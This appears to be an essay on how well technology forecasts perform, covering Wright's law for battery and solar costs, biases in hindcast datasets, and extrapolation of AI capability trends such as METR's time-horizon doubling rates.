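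Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Experts' forecasts seem to stay too close to what they consider a normal pace, so their errors are largest when a technology improves unusually fast or, like nuclear power, gets more expensive.

Batteries are the clearest recent example of costs falling faster than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries, which pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached about that price in 2024. The paper proposes using Wright's law instead. Cost has fallen by 28 percent with each doubling of production, which gives a forecast of $27 per kilowatt-hour for 2050.

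The $27 forecast for 2050 depends on how fast production grows, which Wright's law doesn't predict. Going from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings of total production. At the 60 percent yearly growth that the same article reports, four doublings take about six years, so the price would reach $27 around 2030 and fall below a dollar by 2050. The forecast therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal. The tests by Way and colleagues use the production that actually followed, so they show that Wright's law works when the number of solar panels the world will make is already known.

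The method also needs a long, stable data series. Way and colleagues had only a short, volatile one for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, and their electrolyser forecasts were noticeably worse than those for solar power, wind and batteries. *The structure of technological learning* finds that even with an agreed learning rate, forecasts for electrolysers differ widely depending on whether one counts experience worldwide or by region, and for the whole plant or part by part.

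### When there is no curve to extend

Most questions about future technology have no price series to extrapolate. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80 percent, about eighty or more should have come true. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, with wide differences between fields.

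Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. However, events that experts predicted were more likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

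That finding fits Kurzweil's long-range predictions, where his judgement about software seems to have worked better than his curves for hardware. But predicting when human-level AI will arrive requires answering both questions, and forecasters can use a curve to answer the second only after deciding what level on it corresponds to the event. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data, and that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

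When a new technology lacks cost data, experts' judgement can sometimes fill the gap. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised, rather than estimating costs. Researchers then look up how fast similar technologies have become cheaper. When the method's developers tested it on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

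### Which technologies get into the data

All of these tests are biased in favour of trends. Nagy and colleagues could use a technology only if someone had recorded its cost and production for at least ten years without a gap. People keep such records for products that sell, so the data left out the airship and the household robot of the 1980s, which could have made the average result worse.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further, from 66 technologies to the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this from each complete series, including the years they then used to test their hindcasts. The thirteen they removed included crude oil, sugar and nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. The results therefore show how well one can forecast technologies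 that keep improving. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

The sample is also less varied than "53 technologies" suggests. Thirty-nine of them are chemicals or metals, many from a consultancy's book of 1972, and only four are computer hardware. Long series count for much more than short ones, because each extra year adds both a new starting point and a new target. American milk, with 79 years of prices, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts that are possible without the twenty-year limit, or a third. (Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight left the results much the same.)

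Most of the series have fewer than 25 years of data and follow one product throughout, so they don't test Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when the old one saturates. The exception is computing. Both groups mention evidence that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only for fifty years or less. This agrees with Kurzweil about the twentieth century, but it covers only computing, the field he started from, so it can't show that the same thing happens elsewhere.

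Cost is also one of the easier things to forecast, because cost per unit can be measured every year, even if a modern transistor or television is hardly the same product as its early versions. A new invention has no past values to extrapolate. Falling costs also don't show what people will do with a technology. DNA sequencing improved faster than anything else in the sample, while life expectancy, for which Kurzweil had high hopes, rose slowly.

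### Extrapolating AI

Trends in AI capability share the features that caused errors in the hindcasts. The series are short, the pace has changed, and the unit is harder to define than a dollar. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is probably the most quoted measure. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes.

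| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,570 hours |

The last column ranges from less than two weeks of work to about nine months, at forty hours a week. All three forecasts extend the same measurements by the same method and differ only in the year they start from.

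Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why the choice is difficult. When two years of data are used to forecast two years ahead, half of the error variance comes from not knowing the true rate. More data would reduce that part, and longer histories did give better forecasts in their tests, but more data helps only if the rate has stayed the same. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. At one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have been 78 minutes when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, but METR measured 214. The slow trend's forecast was too low by a factor of nearly three, even though the 196-day estimate includes models from the later, faster period.

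Newer measurements are also above the slow trend. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at "at least 16 hours". For that date, four months after Claude Opus 4.5, the three trends predict 8, 10 and 14 hours. One model is weak evidence, especially at the edge of what METR can measure. Later estimates of the doubling time are less extreme than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June. Doubling every four months means a 64-fold increase in two years. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, but that is only a month of progress at the fastest rate.

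Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At the older rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would have reached 158 or 159 by September 2026, and at the newer rate 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. Extrapolating the newer rate was therefore accurate to about one point, but nothing in the scores up to early 2024 showed that growth would speed up.

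Panels of forecasters have done worse than they would have by extrapolating the recent trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. As with solar power, the experts expected too little from a technology that was improving unusually fast, though some of them allowed for the possibility of such rapid progress.

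METR may need new tests to find out which of the three METR trends is right. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't regard its June figures as robust. Even the slowest trend passes 16 hours within a year of Claude Opus 4.5 and reaches more than 64 hours by late 2027. To check it, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person weeks, and would have to pay people to do them.
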